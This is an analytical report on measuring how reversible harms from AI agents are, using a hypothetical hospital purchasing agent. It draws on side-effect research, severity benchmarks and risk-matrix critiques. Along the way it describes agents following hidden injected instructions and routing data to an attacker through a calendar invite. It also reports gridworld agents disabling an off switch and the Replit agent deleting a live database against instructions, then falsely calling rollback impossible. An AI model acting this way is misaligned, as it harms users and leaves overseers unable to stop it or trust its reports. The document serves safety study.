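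Climate policy is Sunstein's main example. The judge Richard Posner argues for cutting emissions early because greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere and are practically irreversible. He describes such cuts as buying an option to stop or slow warming later at a lower cost. But a power company can't recover what it spends on cleaner equipment if warming turns out to be mild, and using less fossil fuel may mean using more nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. Fisher thought that theory alone couldn't settle whether to invest sooner or later. Sunstein agrees that the answer depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, but he thinks the irreversible losses from climate change are large enough to justify spending more on emissions cuts.

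The same problem can arise for the hospitals. Suppose that without this year's savings the group has to permanently close a clinic, at a loss of 35 million euros. Waiting and learning is now worth 30 − 35 = −5 million, so integrating for good, at 0, is the better choice. The quasi-option value is still 30 million, because learning improves the result of waiting by as much as before, but it is smaller than the loss from closing the clinic.

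One reply is that the two sides are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, accepts that a choice between offshore oil and nuclear power has risks on both sides, but argues that a country could avoid many offshore wells by saving energy, which it says carries no appreciable risk. This is a good reply where such an alternative exists, but someone has to look for one and check that it is safe. The reply doesn't help the hospital group if the agent's savings are the only way to keep the clinic open.

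I would argue, on the numbers alone, that there is a better reply for AI systems when the choices go beyond committing or waiting, as they usually do. If the group can undo the integration for 20 million, integrating now is worth 30 million and also saves the clinic. With the clinic at stake, an integration that the group can undo is better than waiting if undoing it costs no more than 90 million, and better than integrating permanently if undoing it costs less than 80 million. Sunstein's objection is therefore much stronger against delay than against measures that make a change easier to undo.

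Sunstein adds that later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may be able to repair damage more easily. This is quite plausible for software, since AI is already making some programs cheaper to replace. But wealth doesn't help when nothing remains to restore, as with an extinct species, and waiting may leave later generations with fewer choices. He also warns that the people who bear the burden of keeping an option open aren't always the ones who benefit, and that the burden may fall on those least able to bear it. If the hospital group waits, its managers avoid a risky decision, but the clinic's patients lose their nearest doctor.

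Sometimes it is worth paying to have fewer options. Sunstein compares this to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. The hospitals could sign a five-year contract with a second drip-bag supplier. They could no longer buy every bag from the cheapest seller, but neither the agent nor a manager under pressure to cut costs could drive that supplier out of business by dropping it.

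### Losses that more information can't price

Quasi-option value measures what a decision-maker loses by choosing too early, in the same units as the decision's other gains and losses. Sunstein thinks people who call a loss irreversible often mean instead that what was lost was unique and nothing could replace it. For example, the profits from logging don't console someone who mourns a species that the logging wiped out.

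He doesn't conclude that such things are infinitely valuable. People accept some risks to their children and limit what they pay to protect a beach. He argues that a price can guide a decision without describing everything that was lost. An assessor can reflect this by naming the loss alongside any figure in euros, for example "the only clinic in the valley" or "the last staff who know the manual procedure".

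Unique losses can also result from either using the agent or waiting. A patient might die because a faulty order from the agent delays a treatment, or because a clerk makes the same mistake during the year of waiting.

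## Can reversibility be measured?

The hospital group's best choice depended on the cost of undoing the integration, which was an invented number that someone would have to estimate in a real case. AI researchers have exact measures of reversibility for small simulated worlds and rougher ratings for the actions of agents built on language models. For hospitals and markets, the best evidence probably comes from asking people to restore something and timing how long it takes.

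### Which states can an agent still reach?

An agent trained only to cross a room quickly will walk straight through a vase that stands in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, try to prevent this kind of needless damage. They don't ban irreversible actions, because an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. Instead, they subtract a penalty at every step, so that the agent receives

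$$r - \beta d$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state used for comparison, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the time the agent saves by breaking the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

The calculation of $d$ starts with reachability, $R(x; y)$, which is 1 if the agent is already in state $y$ and 0 if it can never get there from $x$. In a predictable world, a state $n$ steps away has reachability $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state three steps away has reachability 0.73. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), every state the agent can reach has reachability 1, however many steps away it is.

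The simplest penalty is unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. Its weakness is that any irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Relative reachability fixes this by looking at all the states in the set $S$, not only the baseline:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(\text{baseline}; s) - R(\text{current}; s),\ 0\big)$$

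Suppose a world has four states, all of which the agent could reach from the baseline. The agent then makes two of them unreachable. Without discounting, the penalty is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. With discounting, delays count too. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and one of the states was one step away but is now five, its reachability falls from 0.9 to 0.59, which adds about 0.08 to the penalty.

The measure therefore covers how fully and how quickly the agent can restore something. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost, since a state can be one step away even if that step is ruinously expensive.

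Relative reachability also measures only what the agent can restore. The hospitals' purchasing agent could convert the stock records back to the old format in a minute, so the penalty for the conversion would be almost zero, but the staff couldn't read the records without the agent. An assessor who wants to know whether the hospitals can recover would have to calculate reachability for the staff, with the agent switched off.

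### Compared with what?

Choosing a baseline is as much of a problem here as choosing between Bob's old and new preferences was. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms divided into squares.

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

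They then compared the outcome with the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. This solved the sushi problem but created a new one. In the next test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. With discounting, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on to break, which cancelled the penalty for changing what would have happened. The undiscounted version left the vase alone after rescuing it, because moving a vase off a belt is reversible and so there was no penalty to cancel.

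The third baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. This avoided both problems. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the researchers simulated what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline.

In another test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The unreachability penalty failed with every baseline. After either push, the agent can't restore the exact starting position, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. The penalty was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route. An assessor who insists on exact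 restoration can likewise treat a largely reversible harm as equivalent to a permanent one.

These results are encouraging for such simple worlds, but the researchers used information that a company wouldn't have. For each penalty and test, they tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of the behavior they wanted. A hospital, for example, has no score that covers every kind of damage, and if it had one, it could train the agent on that score directly.

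Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so compared with that baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the purchasing agent did nothing, the hospitals would order no drip bags and all three suppliers might close, so driving only two of them out of business would look like an improvement. The hospitals' usual ordering pattern would be a more sensible baseline, but someone has to choose it and keep it up to date.

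### Which states matter?

Relative reachability also treats all states as equally important. A world consisting only of the three drip-bag suppliers, each either open or closed, has eight states. Suppose a supplier that closes can never reopen. When the first one closes, four of the eight states become unreachable, and the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. If each closure is compared with the moment just before it, the penalty is 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. For patients, the third closure is by far the worst, because it leaves the hospitals with no drip bags.

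Giving some states more weight would solve this, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. But people can't rate every state of a hospital. Even a warehouse with 100 products and ten possible stock levels for each has $10^{100}$ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computing the measure exactly also requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, so Krakovna and colleagues expect any practical version to use a small set of representative states.

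Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. It asks how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals $\mathcal{R}$ if it switched to them now. Let $V_r$ be the best total reward it could get for goal $r$. The penalty is the average change:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left| V_r(\text{baseline}) - V_r(\text{current}) \right|$$

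Suppose an action reduces what the agent could achieve for one goal from 10 to 4 and raises it for another from 6 to 9. The penalty is the average size of the two changes, (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. If only losses counted, it would be (6 + 0)/2 = 3.

Another test, designed by Turner and colleagues, gives a reason to penalize an agent for gaining abilities. In it, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch with either of the two measures. Agents penalized for any change left it alone. Staying switched on keeps an agent's options open, so a penalty for lost options gives it no reason to let people stop it. But penalizing every change also discourages improvements that people want.

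In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested their method in larger worlds using SafeLife, a set of randomly generated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Random goals are convenient because nobody has to write them, but they don't show which losses people would mind most. Another 2020 method, from some of the researchers who developed relative reachability, rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

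### Learning reversibility from the order of events

In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues found a way to estimate reversibility without a list of states or goals. Shuffled frames from a film of a vase falling and breaking are easy to put back in order, because broken vases don't reassemble, but frames of someone opening and closing a door are much harder to sort. The researchers trained a program to predict which of two moments in an agent's experience came first. When its predictions are reliably correct, the change between those moments is probably irreversible.

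An agent can use this estimate to avoid irreversible actions while it explores, or to refuse any action that the program rates as too hard to undo. The researchers tried both in simulated environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which one bad push can leave a box stuck. In simpler tasks, such as crossing a garden without trampling the grass, their agents learned to avoid side effects entirely.

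This approach is attractive because it needs only a record of past events, which many organizations already have. But a record shows only what people did, which may be much less than what they could have done, so the method can mistake a change that nobody has reversed for one that can't be reversed. For example, if no hospital has ever gone back to ordering by hand after switching to an agent, the record always shows manual ordering first and the agent second. The program would then classify the switch as irreversible, even if going back would take only a week.

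### A severity scale for agent actions

Language-model agents send emails and edit files, so nobody can list all the states they might reach. Researchers rate their actions instead. The seven-level scale that Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, proposes makes reversibility one of its criteria:

| Level | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful | Completed only the user's own task |
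| L1 | Tried something harmful, but a control blocked it | Called a tool that a defense had removed |
| L2 | Reversible action that affects only the user | Created a draft |
| L3 | Irreversible action that affects only the user | Deleted a file |
| L4 | Affected another party or shared data | Emailed data to an outsider |
| L5 | Expanded someone's access | Shared a file with an outsider |
| L6 | Chain of harmful actions that get worse | Sent data out, then deleted the record |

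An episode gets the level of its worst action, or L6 if it contains such a chain. Reversibility separates L2 from L3, but an action that reaches another party ranks higher, whether or not it can be reversed. Deleting the user's only copy of a thesis would be L3, while sending a stranger an unwanted calendar invitation on an attacker's behalf would be L4.

Owiredu-Ashley used a program to assign a level to each of 410 episodes in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. An attacker had hidden instructions in the documents that the agent read. Three AI judges then rated 188 of the episodes from a plain description of what the agent did. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

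That figure doesn't show that the judges can recognize irreversible actions. By the program's count, no episode was at L2, so the judges never had to tell a reversible harm from an irreversible one that affected the same person. Of the 188 episodes, 173 were at L0 or L4, so the judges mostly had to distinguish harmless episodes from those in which the agent contacted an outsider, which is much easier.

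All three judges also rated every L6 chain as L4. Owiredu-Ashley treats this as a blind spot, and it could be a serious one, because an agent that leaks data and then deletes the evidence makes the leak harder to discover and repair. But there were only three such episodes, and the ratings are partly explained by how L6 is defined. Each harmful action must be worse than the last, yet the scale puts emailing an outsider at L4 and deleting an email at L3, so the judges may have been following the written rule.

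The program looks up reversibility in a table with one entry per tool. Deleting a file counts as irreversible because the simulated drive has no way to restore it, and Owiredu-Ashley points out that some of these entries would change on a drive that keeps old versions. Reversibility also depended on circumstances in the case of the surplus surgical gowns, which the hospitals could return only because of the supplier's policy. Someone has to fill in the table again for each new system.

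A table that classifies tools by reversibility can still misjudge an action. In one episode, a defense had removed the email tool, so the agent carried out the attacker's instructions by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. The table lists creating an event as reversible because the user can cancel it. But the attacker can read the invitation first, and canceling won't take that information back. The episode still scored L4 on the scale because it reached an outsider, so the error didn't affect the rating.

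### Changing only reversibility

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, try to isolate reversibility from other aspects of risk. They start with 157 recorded agent runs whose risks arise in ordinary use, without an attacker. They stop each run at a decision point and ask a model what it would do next. Then they create variations that change one of six properties:

- how harmful the action's direct result is
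- how many people, files or systems it touches
- how vulnerable the target is
- how much else depends on the target
- whether anyone can stop the action beforehand
- whether anyone can undo it afterward

To make an action less reversible, the researchers might replace a tool that moves files to a recycle bin with one that deletes them permanently. They change only the user's messages and the environment's responses, and keep the agent's earlier reasoning and actions the same, character for character. Three AI models then check whether the intended property changed and the others didn't. Of 916 usable variations, 650 passed.

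The benchmark's rules for borderline cases are useful elsewhere too. Whether a backup exists counts toward reversibility, while the sensitivity of the data is a separate property. Permanently deleting worthless temporary files is therefore irreversible but affects a target that isn't sensitive. The rules count practical consequences as well as technical ones. Posting a confidential document publicly is irreversible even if the post is later deleted, because other people may have read it. A table of tools like Owiredu-Ashley's would miss these practical consequences.

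The finished benchmark has 1,249 items, 112 of which vary reversibility. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on it. When a model couldn't safely do what the user asked, items that varied oversight had the highest average rate of unsafe actions (60%), followed by items that varied scale (57%). Items that varied reversibility had a lower rate than both.

Some scenarios are more dangerous than others, so that result doesn't mean the models handled irreversible situations well. A better test is to change a scenario that a model handled safely and see whether it still acts safely. When the researchers removed the chance to stop an action beforehand, 45 of 86 safe responses became unsafe. When they increased the scale, 14 of 78 did. They don't report this figure for reversibility, so it remains unclear whether models take more care when nobody can undo a mistake.

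Small differences between the properties may not mean much. The AI judges agreed with people on whether an action was safe in 66 of 84 cases (79%). Changing one property of a realistic story without affecting another is also hard, and the reviewers who checked for this were AI models too. Still, this seems the most promising design so far for testing how agents respond to irreversibility, because it doesn't require anyone to delete real data.

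### Can an agent judge what it can undo?

An agent may know that an action is irreversible and do it anyway. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that language models often recognize a command that deletes everything on a computer as dangerous when asked about it, but miss the same kind of risk in the middle of a task, or even run such a command themselves. Shang and colleagues tested five leading models, which were stronger. When there was no safe way to fulfill a request, these models recognized the risk in their written reasoning and still acted unsafely in 10% to 17% of cases. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better.

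An agent can also be wrong about whether people can recover from what it did. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted his live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

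Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said that users could restore the company's backups with one click and that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. The agent had therefore made a confident claim about the system without information about its recovery features. Replit also began to separate test databases from live ones, which limits the damage even if an agent's assessment of that damage is wrong.

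The agent's mistaken belief that the deletion was permanent was safer than a mistaken belief that a backup existed, which might lead an agent to delete the only copy. An agent that thinks a deletion is permanent might ask for permission first, although this one didn't. Even so, a user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. One incident doesn't show how often agents get this wrong, but it does show why an assessor shouldn't rely on an agent's own description of what is recoverable when someone could check by restoring a backup.

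### How many agent actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. The company analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to external recipients as an example of an irreversible action.

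The figure may not apply outside software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programmers usually keep old versions of their code, so they can undo most edits in seconds. An agent that schedules surgeries or negotiates with suppliers might take irreversible actions much more often.

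Even a small share can add up to many irreversible actions. At 0.8%, an agent that takes 500 actions a week would take about four irreversible ones, or roughly 200 a year. Most would be harmless, like an ordinary email to a customer. The percentage measures only how often agents take irreversible actions, so an email counts as much as a deleted database.

Measuring reversibility also depends on what information is available. Anthropic used automated software to study the interactions, and a record of a deletion may not show whether a backup exists elsewhere. The Replit case shows that even the agent that deleted the data can be wrong about whether there is a backup.

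### Many reversible actions can add up to an irreversible result

The purchasing agent drove two drip-bag suppliers out of business without placing an irreversible order. Suppose one of them starts with $600,000 in savings and loses $25,000 each month that the agent orders nothing from it. The supplier would survive if the agent started ordering again at any time in the first 23 months. After 24 months without orders, it runs out of money and closes. An assessor who rated each month's decision separately would call nearly all of them reversible and might blame the closure on the last one.

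Owiredu-Ashley's L6 wouldn't cover this, because it applies to chains of actions that are each harmful, and buying from the cheapest supplier isn't harmful. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering it. It uses 629 records of agents at work, 523 of them risky, to study failures that arise without an attacker, stay hidden and spread through a long task until they cause serious harm. Rating a whole task can reveal damage that is invisible in any one step. But the supplier's decline would span two years and hundreds of separate tasks, so even a careful reader of each record could miss it.

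The assessor would do better to track what the agent is using up. In this example, that is the supplier's savings, which fall from 24 months' worth to 12 after a year. The hospitals may not be able to see the supplier's accounts, but they can ask how long it could continue without their orders. For skills, the assessor might track how many staff can still order by hand and when they plan to retire.

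### Exit drills

The most direct way to find out whether people can restore something is to have them try. In an exit drill, an organization temporarily switches off a system, and its staff try to manage without it. Hospitals already practice for power cuts, and IT departments test their backups by restoring them.

EU law already requires something like this in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms must prepare and test exit plans for outside technology services, including AI services, that support their critical functions. But a test can be much less demanding than actually switching a service off, and a plan that seems workable when discussed in a meeting may fail when someone tries to carry it out.

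Suppose one of the hospitals switches off the purchasing agent for three days every year and has staff order by phone. The results might look like this:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Orders correct on the first day | 80% | 45% |
| Time until 95% of orders are correct | 2 days | More than 3 days |
| Extra staff cost | $6,000 | $15,000 |

These invented figures describe how completely, how quickly and at what cost the staff can restore ordering. They also show a trend that no test of the agent would reveal. The hospital should also record who did the work, because if the agent's supplier had to send three engineers, the hospital can't yet leave that supplier.

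An assessor should report how complete the recovery is separately from how long it takes, because combining these results into one score can hide a permanent loss. Engineers who study earthquakes often use such a score, adding up how much function a city loses over time until it recovers. Suppose the hospital's ordering falls to 40% of normal and recovers steadily to 100% over 30 days. The hospital loses the equivalent of nine days' orders. If ordering instead falls to 90% and stays there, the loss after 90 days is also nine days' orders, but it keeps growing.

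A drill can make an organization look better prepared than it is. Staff who know the date can stock up beforehand, and they may quietly consult the agent if it is still running on standby. A three-day drill won't show whether the manual procedure would exhaust people after three weeks. Even if ten drills all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and that assumes each drill is as hard as a real emergency.

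Drills can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent, for example if ordering by phone delays a patient's treatment. The hospital can reduce this risk by starting with office supplies and choosing a quiet week, but the drill is then a weaker test of whether it could order drip bags in a crisis. No drill can show how to restore a patient's privacy after a leak. For harms to people, the assessor may have to record that there is no known way to repair them.

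Markets are hard to test because the hospitals can't close a factory to see whether another one opens. The hospitals can still place a real order with the second supplier each year and record how long it takes to arrive and what it costs.

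## Should reversibility be rated separately from magnitude and likelihood?

An exit drill shows how long a hospital needs to recover without an AI system and what that costs. The assessor can include those figures in the estimate of the harm's magnitude or use them for a separate reversibility rating. The choice mostly depends on whether the assessor measures magnitude at one moment or adds it up over time.

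### Scoring the purchasing agent's three changes

Suppose the gown order, the rebuilt software and the supplier closures are equally likely, so only their severity matters. The amounts below are invented and in millions of euros. The gown order would probably cost much less than shown, and a euro lost in ten years counts the same as a euro lost today.

- (A) The wrong gown order costs 2 once, for fees, freight and storage.
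- (B) The rebuilt software costs 0.4 a year in mistakes and delays. Replacing it takes 18 months and costs 3.
- (C) The supplier closures make drip bags more expensive, which costs 0.5 a year until a new factory opens after ten years.

| | Running loss in the first year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: gown order | 2 | 2 |
| B: rebuilt software | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.5 + 3 = 3.6 |
| C: supplier closures | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

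The gown order causes the largest first-year loss of the three, followed by the closures and then the software. The closures cause the largest total loss, and the gown order causes the smallest. An assessor who uses first-year losses therefore still has to correct for how long the harms from the closures and the software last, whereas total losses already include duration. Discounting at 5% a year would reduce the closures' total loss to about 3.9 but wouldn't change the ranking.

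The total also depends on whether repair is worth the money. If the hospitals keep the rebuilt software, they lose 0.4 a year, or 3.6 over nine years, so replacing it makes sense only if they would otherwise keep it longer than that. If they plan to buy a new system in five years anyway, they should keep the rebuilt software until then, and the total is 2, the same as for the gowns.

In one respect, none of these losses is reversible. Sunstein points out that "all losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear". Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, and neither do the staff who spend an afternoon returning gowns. If a separate reversibility rating counted lost time, every harm would get the worst score and the rating would be useless.

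Sunstein says that whether an event is reversible depends on how narrowly someone describes it. The staff can't get back a particular afternoon in March, but they can get back to having the right number of gowns. Anyone rating reversibility therefore has to name the condition to be restored. The value of the lost afternoon should be counted in the total.

### Counting the same years twice

Some scoring rules raise the score of any irreversible harm. A rule that doubled the score would put the supplier closures at 10 instead of 5. But the closures count as irreversible because hospitals have to wait ten years for a new factory, and the total of 5 already includes all ten years, so doubling it would count the wait twice.

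The doubled score could lead the hospital group to spend 7 to avoid losing 5. If the group could prevent the closures by paying the rival suppliers 7 to stay open, a score of 10 would make the payment look worthwhile.

Doubling also fails with first-year losses, because it is too small a correction. It raises the closures from 0.5 to 1, still below the gowns at 2. To get from first-year losses to totals, the assessor would have to multiply the gowns by 1, the software by 9 and the closures by 10, and nobody can know those multipliers without working out the totals first.

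Multiplication does work if magnitude means the loss before anyone recovers anything. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans:

$$\text{severity} = \text{magnitude} \times (1-\psi)$$

Here $\psi$, the recoverability, is the chance that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a fake invoice for €100,000. If the hospital has a 90% chance of noticing in time and an 80% chance of then getting the money back, recoverability is 72% and severity is €28,000. Raising that figure again because the payment is hard to reverse would count irreversibility twice.

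Even with this formula, the assessor has a good reason to record recoverability before combining it with other factors. Someone who attacks an agent may also delete the logs that people need to notice the damage. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack lowers recoverability from 85% to 25%, so the unrecovered share becomes five times as large. Harmful actions also become more frequent and reach further. Multiplying the averages of these factors gives an expected financial loss of $838 per customer session, but the simulation's true average is $1,775 because an attack worsens all the factors at once. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. Its cause is realistic, though, and an assessor who saw only the combined figure couldn't spot it.

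Careful definitions can prevent overlap between magnitude and reversibility. Shang and colleagues, for example, define the harm of an action's direct result separately from whether anyone can undo it, so how long a harm lasts isn't counted in both.

Longer lists of dimensions are more likely to contain items that overlap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites earlier work that lists eleven dimensions of harm, with severity, reversibility, impact and timeframe as separate items. The overlap doesn't matter if the list only serves as a set of reminders, but a company that scored each item and added the scores could count the same harm four times, such as ten years without a second supplier.

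### What if nobody knows the future losses?

The total of 5 for the closures assumes that the cost of drip bags over the next ten years is known. An error in the estimated yearly loss matters much more for some harms than for others. Every extra million a year adds 1.5 million to the total for the software, because the hospitals can replace it within 18 months, but 10 million to the total for the closures. If both turn out to cost 2 million a year, the software totals 6 million and the closures 20 million.

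An assessor who reports only 3.6 and 5 leaves out this difference. Reporting 18 months and ten years alongside the totals makes it obvious.

This argument is weaker if the assessor can estimate the probabilities of the possible losses. Suppose the closures are equally likely to cost 0.1 or 0.9 million a year. The average total is still 5 million, and it already includes the bad case. Recovery time therefore adds most to the assessment when nobody can estimate those probabilities. This is also when persistence and irreversibility lead to precaution in Klinke and Renn's scheme.

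A total can also omit quasi-option value, but an assessor who has already compared acting now with waiting to learn has included it.

### Do coarse scales hide duration?

Most assessors choose a band on a scale instead of reporting a total. A band from €1 million to €10 million would include the gowns, the software and the closures, even though the largest total is two and a half times the smallest. Cox (2008) calls this range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

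A separate rating for reversibility would distinguish the gowns from the closures, but so would narrower bands or printing the totals. The new rating would also have bands. If "hard to reverse" starts at one year, the software, which takes 18 months to reverse, gets the same rating as the closures, which take ten years.

Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose an assessor scores likelihood as 1 below 10% and 2 above it, scores severity as 1 below €1 million and 2 above it, and multiplies the two scores. A 9% chance of losing €9 million scores 1 × 2 = 2. An 11% chance of losing €1.1 million scores 2 × 2 = 4, although its expected loss is about a seventh as large.

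Cox warns that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more frequent harms tend to be the less severe ones. Permanent harms may well fit this pattern, since an organization that often suffered serious ones would soon have to change what it does. If so, adding reversibility as a third coarse scale wouldn't fix the problem.

Rating reversibility separately would also give assessors one more thing to disagree about. According to Cox, different users can already reach opposite ratings of the same risk, because placing uncertain consequences in a severity band takes judgment. If two assessors agree on severity 80% of the time and, independently, on reversibility 80% of the time, they agree on both only 64% of the time.

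This is a fair objection to a label such as "hard to reverse", but it is weaker when assessors state how long reversal would take, what it would cost and who would do it. If one assessor writes "18 months, €3 million, by our own IT staff" and another writes "four months, €1 million, by the supplier", they still disagree, but their managers can see what they disagree about, and a drill can help to settle it.

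### Losses that money can't make up for

Suppose a shortage of drip bags after the closures leads to a patient's death. An assessor could count the death as, say, 3 and add it to the financial loss of 5. The total of 8 may be useful for setting a safety budget, but a manager can't tell from it that it includes a death. Nagaraj and Lee similarly think that no defensible exchange rate converts leaked records or breaches of regulations into dollars, and that choosing one anyway "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

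This is a good reason to report some losses separately, but reversibility isn't quite the right test for choosing them. The €2 million that the hospitals spent on returning gowns may be gone for good, yet an insurer could fully compensate them. A patient who waits in pain for a week because of a late order recovers fully, but money doesn't make up for the week of pain. The assessor should therefore ask both whether someone can restore the earlier condition and whether compensation would make up for the loss.

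Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, offer a broader ethical argument. They sort 66 types of harm into eleven categories and describe how eleven ethical theories treat irreversibility and duration. The last column of this table compares the reasons they give for five of the theories:

| Theory | Irreversibility | Duration | Same reason? |
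|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Matters because the damage lasts | Matters because suffering adds up | Yes |
| Ethics of care | Matters because people may never repair a relationship | Matters because long harm threatens trust and care | Partly |
| Pragmatism | Matters because it limits future options | Matters because unresolved harm is a practical problem | No |
| Existentialist ethics | Matters because it leaves no chance of redemption | Matters because it deepens responsibility | Partly |
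| Deontology (duty-based ethics) | Secondary, because the act is wrong anyway | Of little importance, for the same reason | Neither adds much |

Khan and Prithula write that a harm's ethical score "rises sharply" when the harm is both long-lasting and irreversible. A utilitarian should object that this counts the same suffering twice, because both properties matter to a utilitarian for the same reason. A pragmatist has a better case for separate ratings, because losing future options differs from suffering for longer, but quasi-option value already covers the loss of options.

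Their use of "irreversible" also causes problems. They say that irreversible harm removes the possibility of "repair or compensation", which implies that either one is enough to make a harm reversible. This helps explain why they rank financial and occupational harm as the most reversible category, since insurance and welfare payments can cover it, even though those payments don't restore a lost career.

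They also rank damage to infrastructure as less reversible than bodily harm, partly because a collapsing bridge may kill people, but those deaths should count as bodily harm. Some of their explanations for duration also appear next to the wrong harm. The one for infrastructure, for example, discusses data breaches and software patches. The rankings are therefore not a good basis for scoring real incidents.

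Their claim that rights-based ethics treats reversibility as a minor factor is also surprising, because the UN's human-rights principles for companies make whether a harm can be remedied one of the three parts of its severity. The two positions are compatible if reversibility matters little to whether an act was wrong but a lot to what should be done next. Someone can believe that leaking psychiatric records violates patients' rights however quickly the hospital takes the records down, and also that the hospital should first help the patients whom nobody will be able to help later.

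In Khan and Prithula's account of the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, irreversible harm to the least advantaged people is especially serious because nothing can offset it. This suggests it would be useful for the assessor to also record who bears a permanent loss, without turning this into a multiplier. For example, if drip bags become scarce, a large city hospital may find another source while a rural clinic has to send patients away.

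### Four ways to use reversibility

An assessor can include reversibility in total magnitude, multiply a score by it, report it separately, or use it as a gate (a rule that stops an action until some condition is met). The designs lead to different decisions, as the supplier closures illustrate:

| Design | Record for the closures | Decision it can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include it in the total | €5 million | How much to spend on prevention, including staged release | Forecasting ten years of losses |
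| Multiply a score | 5 × 2 = 10 | The order of a list | Double counting or arbitrary numbers |
| Report it separately | €5 million; ten years; needs an outside investor | A funded exit plan or an expiry date | More work and more disagreement |
| Use it as a gate | An approval request, if someone has rated the orders as irreversible | Human approval or a ban | Interruptions, and slow changes that nobody notices |

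### Including it in the total

A total helps most when a company has to decide how much a precaution is worth. Suppose the hospital group can connect two hospitals to the agent at a time, instead of all ten at once, and ask the drip-bag suppliers about their finances before each step. This staged release delays €0.6 million in savings but cuts the chance of the closures from 20% to 5%.

If the group uses the total loss of €5 million, the staged release avoids an expected loss of 15% × €5 million = €0.75 million, which is worth the delay. If it uses only the first-year loss, the figure falls to €0.075 million, and the group would connect all ten hospitals at once. If it doubles the score, the staged release would seem to be worth €1.5 million, and the group might accept a delay that costs twice as much as it saves.

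The total only works if it includes rare disasters. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation without safeguards, only 1% of sessions lose more than about $17,000, but the average loss in those sessions is about $166,000. A manager who looks only at the $17,000 threshold, a common type of measure in finance, could miss most of the irreversible loss.

### Multiplying a score

Multiplying ratings is the easiest design because it needs only two numbers from a form. But those numbers usually come from ordinal scales, which rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists arithmetic on such scales among 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends fully quantitative methods instead.

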